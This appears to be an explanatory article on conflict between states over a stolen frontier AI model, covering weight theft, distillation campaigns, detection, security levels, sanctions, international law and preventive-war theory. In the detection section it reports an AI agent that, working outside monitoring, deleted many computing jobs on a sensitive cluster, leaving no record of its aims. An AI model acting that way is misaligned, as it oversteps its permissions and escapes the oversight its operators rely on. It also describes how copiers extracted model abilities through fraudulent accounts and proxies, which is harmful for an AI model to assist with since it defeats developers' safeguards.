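# Interstate conflict over a stolen AI system: threats, escalation and the demand for return or deletion

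## What is taken when an AI model is stolen

An interstate conflict over a stolen AI system begins when one government concludes that another has taken one of its country's most capable AI models. The wronged state could protest, impose sanctions, demand the model's return or deletion, or threaten or use force. No government has yet faced such a crisis in public, so people who write about it reason from bargaining theory, past disputes over captured and copied technology, and policy exercises. They usually cast the United States as the victim and China as the thief. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, but the stolen model would have to be one that its Chinese makers had kept secret. Most of the frontier Chinese models that outsiders know about are free for anyone to download, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, so there is no need to steal them.

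*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. Such a model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, computers turn the text into numbers, combine those with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations, and produce the answer a fragment at a time. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves running enormous quantities of text and practice tasks through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output improves. Training takes a great deal of money, data and compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on), and the result is a file. RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because whoever holds them can exploit that investment without repeating it.

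### Why "return" restores nothing

Weight theft means copying that file without permission. The developer still has the original and can go on running and selling the model, so it loses only exclusive possession. A rival that obtains a state's aircraft can make good the loss by returning it, but a thief who returns a file of weights only gives the developer a duplicate of what it already has, and gives up nothing if it keeps another copy.

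A demand for return therefore makes sense only as a demand to delete every copy. That includes backups, copies the thief has passed to its own agencies and companies, and versions its engineers have altered by further training. It arguably also includes models that contain none of the stolen weights. The opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a "take and transfer" approach. Developers would use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to move a stolen model's abilities into smaller and cheaper ones. The thief could then delete the original file in good faith and keep much of what it had wanted from the theft. The longer the victim waits to make its demand, the more time the thief has to do this.

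### Weights, secrets, outputs, chips and people

A state that steals "an AI" might take any of several different things, and what the victim can demand depends on which it took.

A state that steals a model's weights has a working model as soon as it can load the file. The stolen model comes without its safety filters, which run as separate software. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, offered one set of weights under two names. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Fable 5 went on general release with a broad set of blocking filters, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and stayed open only to invited users. Because the weights were the same, anyone who stole the Fable 5 file would also have had Mythos 5.

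The thief would still need compute. Running one copy takes far less than training did, but the uses that would most alarm a rival government, such as thousands of copies searching software for flaws or doing research in parallel, take a lot. The thief would also need engineers, and software to spread the model across many chips and connect it to tools, none of which is in the weights. The weights also contain no instructions for training the next model, so their value falls as the victim develops newer models, unless the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research. The Cipher Brief article treats that speedup as one of the main dangers.

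Algorithmic secrets are the methods by which a company trains better models than its rivals with the same chips. They are much smaller than a model's weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional scenario AI 2027, assumed about 2 terabytes for the weights of a frontier model and 1 kilobyte for a serious leak of secrets, which is a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information from a company's past month of work. (On those figures the weights are two billion times larger; Dean wrote "around a million".) The same forecast assumed that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are a forecaster's assumptions from April 2025 and nobody has measured them, but the difference in size is hard to dispute. A thief who steals only secrets has no model to run at first and needs training compute,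 data, capable engineers and months of work to build one. But the secrets stay useful for longer than a copy of the weights, because a better method can improve every later model. Deleting the stolen files would achieve little, because the thief's researchers would still know the methods.

A state or company that distils a model takes only its outputs, the answers the model gives to anyone who pays for access. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They added that companies that do this develop frontier models significantly faster and at lower cost. The copier gets an imperfect version of the abilities that show in the answers. It needs its own base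 model, the compute to train it, and continued access to the victim's service.

Distillation can involve a modest number of transcripts. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful at roughly 10,000, provided that they produce a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company has tried to make transcripts less useful to copiers by showing users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. In its own trials, this clearly reduced copiers' gains in coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed.

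Almost none of the above applies to chips. A state that seizes or diverts them gains capacity to train and run models but still needs a model worth running. The owner cannot use them while they are gone. An inspector can count them, and returning them restores the earlier position, except for the time lost.

Losing staff is closer to losing secrets, because an employee who comes home cannot take back what he or she told the other side. An employee who defects, or who reports to a foreign service under pressure, brings know-how that is most useful to a state that already has compute and a competent team. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that people using false identities had applied for its jobs and that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they joined. The company has hired people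 from American intelligence to monitor its workforce, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with privileged access at a leading American company were leaking to the other side, roughly the rate of spying on the Manhattan Project.

### How a victim would find out

Copying an AI model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner has no missing files to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a 2026 incident in which an AI agent working outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Staff learned what was happening only because the jobs had disappeared, and they had no monitoring record from which to check what the agent had been trying to do. An intruder who copied weights without deleting anything would not leave even that sign.

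The warning might come from the developer's own network. In plans dated October 2024, Anthropic described automated alerts on access to its weights and decoy files of fake weights, which nobody has an honest reason to open. By August 2026, its controls also included caps on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Such an alarm can show that data left, and perhaps how much, but it shows less about who received it. It also depends on good records, which companies are still assembling. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive, central records of all the company's critical AI development work.

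Intelligence services could also identify the thief directly, through an informant inside the rival's programme or an intercepted message. But a government that publishes such evidence risks losing the source, so it may be certain who the thief is and still have little evidence it can show its allies or the state it accuses.

Resemblance is the weakest clue, because one would expect a rival's model to make the same odd mistakes as the victim's, or write in the same manner, after either weight theft or distillation. If the three agencies are right about the scale of distillation since 2024, it would explain some likeness between Chinese and American models. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a given output came from a specific set of weights, but it runs on the company's own systems. A victim would have no such access to a rival's data centre, and if the thief used the model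 only in secret, the victim would have no outputs to compare.

Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an operation and with what confidence, therefore involves several separate judgements. Investigators have to decide whether a complete copy left at all, who took it, whether a government ordered the theft or merely benefited from it, and whether the copy is in use. They could be confident about one of these and guessing at another. In the advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a hedged claim that stops well short of alleging government direction. The agencies were this cautious about activity that had passed through American companies' own services in millions of exchanges, and a single quiet copy would leave much less evidence.

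Nobody has published a figure for how long a thief would typically hold stolen weights before the victim noticed. Dean supposed, as a premise of a story, that the US government would learn of a theft within a month. Two lapses at Anthropic, neither of them a theft of weights, suggest that a month could be optimistic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors who had obtained an access key used the company's models outside their assigned work, and that this access stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped the company off in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed off the access by the end of the day. State operatives would presumably take more trouble to hide than these few contractors did. In the other case, the company's biological safety filters were off for one large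 group of contractors for eleven months, and the setting that turned them off also disabled the log that would have recorded flagged material.

A private company would probably be the first to have evidence of a theft, and it has commercial reasons to investigate quietly before telling anyone. The government might not even know what the company had lost. The Cipher Brief article argues that unreleased internal models are the most valuable target, and that foreign hackers could end up knowing more about them than American national security officials do. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in August 2026 that it held a model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, and it was less confident than before in its own assessment of that model's risks. A government deciding how strongly to react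 to the loss of such a model would depend heavily on the developer's account of it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) has proposed defining any unauthorised removal of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

### Protection against states

The common standard for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report. The report identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each, and defined five security levels (SLs), as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop. The figures below follow Dean's restatement.

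| Level | Attacker | Budget | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Individual professionals, opportunistic groups | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 professionals |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
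| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

The important step for a conflict between states is from SL3 to SL4. SL4 describes routine state operations, of which there are more than a hundred a year worldwide. A rival power's most capable model would be a likely target for an SL5 effort.

At the end of 2024 Dean put companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and thought that Google might be at SL3. Two years later OpenAI and Anthropic had moved up to SL3 or just below it, according to security reviews described in a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 (retold in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, called this "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable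 nation-state actor". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories could do much more and should be required to. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story.

The exact rating is disputed, but Anthropic had conceded the vulnerability in August. Its risk report put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers armed with previously unknown software flaws, outside the scope of its protections, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. The company had already narrowed its commitments in May 2025, when it changed its security standard to exclude all insiders compromised by a state, rather than only "highly sophisticated" ones. An earlier version of its safety policy said that Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft once AI could greatly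 accelerate AI research. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry at that point, but states that the company cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten policy that February, it cited RAND's view that strong protection against the top state attackers was not yet possible and would need help from national security agencies.

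Work to close the gap is under way but slow. Anthropic aims to complete a major hardening of its systems against attempts to steal its model weights by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that networks isolated from the internet were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, but without matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. The same roadmap gives early 2027 as a plausible date for AI systems that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development. On this timeline, models that would justify a state's best effort to steal them could arrive before the defences against such an effort are ready. For the highest security level, developers have only a first version of a standard to work towards, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

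Anthropic expects stolen weights to become more attractive as better defences against distillation and stricter checks on customers block easier ways of getting at a model's abilities.

### What is on record

A search of the news up to 5 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. The *Financial Times* story was about weak defences and reported no theft. The lack of confirmed cases is thin evidence that no theft has happened, because a victim might not have noticed, and a company or intelligence service that had noticed might keep it secret.

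The confirmed and alleged cases so far involve less than a model's weights. The Cipher Brief article cites two of them. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designs its AI, and in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The Next Web stressed that the contractors who misused Anthropic's models took no weights. If the agencies have described the distillation campaigns correctly, they are by far the largest case so far, and they took only outputs. However, security professionals whom the AI 2027 forecasters polled anonymously at workshops strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

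## Protest, sanctions and law: responses short of force

The nearest real case to a theft of weights came in 2026, when the United States publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models by distillation, protested to Beijing and threatened sanctions. One would expect a government to respond to a theft of weights in the same way. The companies had taken outputs rather than weights, so the injury was smaller and harder to define.

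### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026 the developers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the first complaints, each reporting large-scale attempts to copy its models. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these. The three companies gained access through commercial proxy services, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated traffic to hide it. When Anthropic banned accounts, replacements appeared within hours.

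The government took up the complaint on 23 April, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memo alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill US frontier AI systems". The memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). The White House promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work on best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The next day, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A separate demarche, or formal protest, went to Beijing, according to the cable as described in The Express Tribune's *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

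Penalties came more slowly. An interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing. That month the administration designated Alibaba, BYD and others as "Chinese military companies", but that label depends on a company's military ties, not on copying.

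In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model with downloadable weights. A senior White House official accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Other officials talked of investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied that the Chinese and American models had been released too close together for the charge to be credible, and promised "all necessary measures" in its defence (Global Times, 2026, *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*). That month, dozens of American startups, many of which presumably liked the low prices of Chinese models, wrote to the administration to argue against broad curbs on foreign AI.

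The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed accusation in an advisory issued on 8 September. They accused six companies, listing the American models each had copied and the skills it had taken. They alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also described a grey market of "transfer stations", proxies that let Chinese customers get around the developers' regional bans.

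Some details of the accusation are odd. The agencies said DeepSeek did the copying for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These could be drafting errors and do not refute the main charge, but Beijing could use them to cast doubt on the rest. A government accusing another of stealing weights would face the same scrutiny.

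China's foreign ministry denied the allegations the next day and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American firms had admitted distilling Chinese models, and warned of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The charge of double standards has some force, because American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. Just Security's proposal for sanctions also discusses this objection.

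The last big document of the year was a joint investigation published on 20 November by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. It found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models, but it gave more attention to the American companies using Chinese models than to the Chinese companies copying American ones. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as firms that had built Chinese models into their products. They recommended penalising illicit extraction, building an American alternative and finding out which Chinese models were running where. The two chairmen observed that a model can be downloaded once, altered, renamed and passed into other products, which makes its descendants much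 harder to trace than equipment.

Washington publicly demanded that the copying stop. No published account reports that it asked for the deletion of R1, Kimi K3 or any other model it believed the Chinese companies had built from American outputs. Deletion would have achieved little, since people all over the world had already downloaded the models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes compliance as the companies ending their campaigns, abandoning their networks of fraudulent accounts and making commitments that outsiders can verify.

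By that standard, little changed. The September advisory alleged that the copying had continued into the middle of 2026, months after the companies first complained. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the United States had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. On 24 November the Commerce Department listed seven companies, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but for suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The clearest changes were defensive. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a method copiers had used to draw out the model's reasoning.

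### What sanctions and chip controls could do

Just Security's proposal for sanctions has three phases, so that each company has a reason to stop copying before the next phase begins. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The president would then declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI. That would allow the government to bar American cloud providers from renting computing power to the companies for training, and to freeze the assets of individual engineers and proxy operators. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the companies' own assets and threaten to do the same to foreign firms that supplied them. At each phase, the government would announce what the companies had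 to do to have the measures lifted.

The Commerce Department had already listed one of the six accused companies, Zhipu (now trading as Z.AI), in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the September advisory, Zhipu had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. The House committees reported that its newest open model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it did not stop it from copying American models or catching up.

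Listings are imperfect partly because companies can reorganise to avoid them. Some Chinese technology companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of a designation. The Commerce Department wrote a rule to extend listings automatically to majority-owned affiliates, then suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Beijing can also retaliate. According to Just Security's proposal, the main danger is Chinese export controls on critical minerals, because the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths. If China were the victim of a theft, the same controls would be one of its best non-military means of pressure.

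Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, raises a broader objection: the United States has tried most of this before. Uren likened the measures in the April memo to those that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren expected them to make some difference, but thought the technology so valuable that Chinese laboratories would work hard to get around them. Uren considers chip controls the strongest tool, but the memo did not mention them, possibly because a summit between Trump and Xi was about two weeks away. As evidence, Uren cites DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its V4 model on Huawei chips, which significantly delayed the release. DeepSeek then finished training the model on Nvidia chips, which shows the limits of the controls.

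After a theft of model weights, tighter chip controls could limit how many copies the thief ran, reducing its gains even if it refused to delete anything. However, these controls take months or years to have an effect and do not apply to chips a country already has. Financial sanctions do not affect the stolen file, but the victim can offer to lift them in exchange for deletion, provided it can check that the deletion is complete.

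### The precedents of 2014 and 2015

The case for sanctions is somewhat better than Uren's summary suggests, because China did once change its behaviour, at least for a while.

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with hacking into American companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy, and into a trade union, to steal trade secrets and internal documents. It was the first time the United States had charged employees of a foreign state with this kind of hacking. China denied the allegations and withdrew from a joint working group on cybersecurity. None of the five has stood trial. With the indictment, the United States showed that it could identify individual officers and would publish its evidence, but the indictment recovered nothing they had taken.

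A year later President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people who profited from cyber theft. In the weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use it. Xi sent a senior envoy to Washington, and the two presidents then announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage.

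The hacking declined for a time. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it followed had fallen by about 90% in two years. The fall had begun around mid-2014, however, more than a year before the understanding, and FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure and American pressure had all contributed. But in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security over a campaign against technology companies and the firms that managed their networks.

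The threat of sanctions probably helped to produce a promise about future conduct, which China partly kept for two or three years. A similar promise would be useful after a theft of weights if the victim mainly feared another theft. But this is weak evidence that sanctions could get a model deleted, since neither the indictment nor the understanding led China to give up anything it had already stolen. The same wording would also leave a loophole, because the two presidents renounced theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security. A government that stole a frontier model could truthfully say that it wanted the model for its security.

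### Is the theft unlawful?

The sanctions described so far need no justification in international law. Lawyers call such measures retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that a state can generally take whether or not anyone has wronged it, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips. The victim state needs to show that the other state broke international law only if it wants to claim a legal right to deletion or to respond in ways that would otherwise be illegal.

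A state whose AI system is stolen by another state will find it difficult to show that the theft broke international law, because no general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime. Most governments that can spy do so, and they typically jail or expel each other's spies without claiming that the state behind them owes reparation. Lawyers disagree about whether international law permits spying, leaves it unregulated, or forbids it when it involves entering another state's territory or computers without consent.

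Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, applied this disagreement to AI. France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory violates its sovereignty, so breaking in to copy weights is unlawful whatever the effects. Most Western states follow something closer to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. To find a violation, these states look for physical damage, a loss of function or interference with inherently governmental work. Copying a file causes none of these, since the victim's servers keep working.

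The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies on the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, which would not cover the theft of an AI system because theft does not force the victim to change any policy. The United States has avoided taking a position on this. Kurosaki's paradox is that both governments took these positions to protect their own spying, and would now struggle to explain why stealing their AI models was illegal. China might find this easier if its models were stolen, because it has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, but it would have to explain its own record.

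Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French and African position, and that the growing value of AI will speed this up. That is possible, but customary law depends on what states do as well as what they declare, and the most active cyber powers still break into each other's networks. Kurosaki also argues that stealing weights is worse than the 2015 theft of 21 million personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, because the victim loses the capability itself. This overstates the injury, because the victim keeps its model and loses only its lead over its rivals, which international law does not protect.

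The victim would also have to connect the theft to the other state. The UN's International Law Commission completed the Articles on State Responsibility in 2001, and courts treat them as largely reflecting customary international law. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for private groups acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The September advisory alleged only Beijing's probable awareness, which would not meet that test. At most, it could support the weaker claim that China had breached a duty not to knowingly let people on its territory harm another state. Governments disagree about how far that duty applies to computer networks.

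### What the thief would owe

If the victim could show both a breach and the state behind it, the Articles would require that state to stop the wrongful act if it is still going on, to offer assurances against repetition where the circumstances call for them, and to make full reparation. The duty to stop may achieve little, because the break-in ended when the intruders left and it is debatable whether keeping the copy is a continuing breach.

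Restitution is more promising. The state that stole the system would have to restore the situation that existed before the theft, which here means deleting every copy. It would be excused only if this were materially impossible or imposed a burden out of all proportion to the benefit. Once engineers have used the stolen model to train others, or a copy has reached third parties, restitution may be impossible, and the victim would be left with a claim for compensation.

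East Timor has made a demand of this sort at the International Court of Justice. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers seized documents and data from the Canberra office of a lawyer advising East Timor in a dispute with Australia. East Timor asked the court to order Australia to return the material and ensure that every copy was destroyed, including any it had passed on to others. In March 2014 the judges ordered Australia to keep the material sealed until they had decided the case. Australia returned it in 2015 and East Timor dropped the case, so the court never ruled on the demand for destruction. The court had jurisdiction only because both countries had accepted its authority in advance. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and the People's Republic of China has never given one, so neither could bring a case like this against the other there without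 the other's consent.

A victim that cannot go to court may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful but that the other state's breach excuses. It might suspend a trade agreement, or break into the thief's network to delete the stolen file. The Articles set strict conditions:

- The aim must be to get the other state to comply, and not to punish it.
- The harm must be in proportion to the injury.
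- The victim must first call on the other state to comply. It should normally also give notice and offer to negotiate, but it can skip this last step when its rights need urgent protection.
- The measures should be reversible as far as possible, and must end once the other state has met its obligations.
- They must not involve the threat or use of force.

Advance notice would give the thief time to make and hide more copies, so the victim would probably claim that urgency justified acting without it.

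Under the positions that most Western governments hold, the law also favours the thief. The theft may have been lawful because it damaged nothing. Deleting the file from the thief's data centre is more likely to violate sovereignty, because it would destroy data and might interrupt a working system. If the theft was lawful, the victim cannot excuse the deletion as a response to a breach. The victim could still plead necessity, which in narrow circumstances excuses an unlawful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki doubts that a silent compromise of AI systems would establish such a peril.

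### Could a theft justify force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, so an ultimatum to delete a model or face bombing is unlawful unless the bombing itself would be lawful. The International Court of Justice tied the legality of a threat to the legality of the threatened force in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

The UN Charter allows two exceptions to its ban on force. The Security Council can authorise force, but China and the United States can each veto that. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The United States has long argued that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

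Copying a file is not an armed attack under either the *Tallinn Manual* or France's broader standard. The *Tallinn Manual* says a cyber operation could be an armed attack if it killed people or caused serious destruction, but it excludes theft and intelligence gathering. France went further than most states in 2019, when it said a cyberattack could also qualify if it caused considerable economic damage, but its example was an operation that crippled critical infrastructure or paralysed much of the country. The theft of a model, however expensive, does not cause disruption on that scale.

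A government that wanted to use force would therefore do better to base its case on what the thief might do next. Many states accept that a country need not wait until it is attacked to defend itself. The classic test comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some governments now read this less literally. In 2017 the British attorney general listed several factors that bear on whether an attack is imminent, including how grave it would be and whether the defender is likely to get another chance to stop it.

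The argument for force is strongest on that last factor. A stolen frontier model could find flaws in the software that runs power grids and hospitals, and help to exploit them faster than people could respond. The victim might get no warning. It might also have only a few days while all the copies were in one place, after which no strike could reach them. The argument is that if imminence depends on the last chance to act, the victim could act in self-defence soon after the theft, well before anyone has launched an attack.

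But the last chance has to be a chance to stop a particular attack, and a theft is poor evidence that one is coming. A state might steal a model to catch up commercially, to improve its own defences or because it fears its rival. The victim holds the same model and may be using it in its own cyber operations. If possessing such a model justified an attack, China would already be entitled to strike American data centres, which no government making this argument would accept.

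The law also requires a state to consider alternatives to force. For example, the victim could use its own copy of the model to find and fix the flaws that the thief's copy would find. Force is hard to defend as necessary if it probably would not remove the danger, as when the thief has kept a copy elsewhere.

State practice gives the argument limited support. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the strike. American practice has since become more permissive. After striking Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, which was already at war with Iran. Many international lawyers rejected that claim, but the United States faced few legal consequences for making it. A government determined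 to destroy a stolen model could probably offer a similar justification.

The victim could make an ordinary claim of anticipatory self-defence if it had good intelligence that the thief was about to use the model in a destructive attack, such as one on the victim's power grid. It would then not matter much whether the attacker had stolen the model or built it.

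## When a theft shifts power enough to make war tempting

A government whose most capable AI model has been stolen might be tempted to attack the thief even without any sign that the thief is about to attack. This would be a preventive attack, in which a state uses force now because it expects to be relatively weaker later. International law provides little justification for such attacks, but governments that fear decline do not always wait for a legal justification. The temptation would depend on how much power the theft shifts, how long the shift lasts and how damaging a war would be. Political scientists have worked out how these factors combine, although most of them had armies and territory in mind.

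### Why governments fight wars that both would rather avoid

War kills people and destroys wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If one has a 70% chance of victory, it could take roughly 70% of what is in dispute, and both would avoid the losses of a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to settle, and gave two main answers. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff. They can also face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it.

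Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength, because the promise might prevent an attack. But its rival knows that once the state is stronger, it can demand more and the rival will have to accept. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect an invasion. This can happen even when neither government is aggressive or badly informed.

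A state that stole model weights might promise, perhaps sincerely, not to use the model to press its territorial claims or demand better terms of trade. But nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the advantage.

Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which they thought would endanger their ally Austria-Hungary, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk war. The theft of an AI system might likewise lead a government to take chances in a crisis that it would otherwise have handled cautiously.

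### A worked example

Suppose the two states dispute a prize, such as territory or influence over their neighbours, that is worth 1 in each period, and that governments value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before. Economists call 0.9 the discount factor. Holding the whole prize for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 10.

In Fearon's model, the winner of a war takes the whole prize for good. If the prize is worth 10, and the victim of the theft would win a war now with probability 0.7 and lose 1 from fighting it, then fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the victim.

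Suppose that the theft will cut the victim's chance of winning to 0.5 from the next period onwards. A war at that point would be worth only 5 − 1 = 4 to the victim, so the thief, which sets the terms once it is stronger, would offer a settlement worth exactly 4. The most the thief can offer before then is the whole prize for the present period. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to the victim, which is less than the 6 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

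| The victim's later chance of winning | Cost of war to the victim | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peaceful deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4.6 | War |
| 0.68 | 1 | 6 | 6.22 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 8 | −1 | At least 1 | Peace |

In the last row, war is very costly, as it would be between states with nuclear weapons. The thief cannot demand more than the whole prize, so the victim gets at least 1 now and at least 0 later, which is better than fighting. With these numbers, if war costs the victim more than 6, no shift in power is large enough to make fighting worthwhile.

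When war costs 1, the break-even point is a later chance of about 0.656, so a loss of less than five percentage points would be enough to start a war. That seems implausibly little. Fearon's model gives this result because the thief makes all the demands after the shift, and so keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated the most that a rising state could credibly offer, and the result is much more favourable to peace. The thief can always fight later, so it will never accept less than a later war would give it, but it could let the victim have everything above that. If war also reduces the thief's payoff by 1, a later war is worth 4 to the thief, which leaves up to 6 of the 10 for the victim. The best peaceful deal is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the victim, so the theft in the first row of the table no longer causes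 a war. War would break out only if the victim's chance of winning fell below about 0.456, a loss of more than 24 points.

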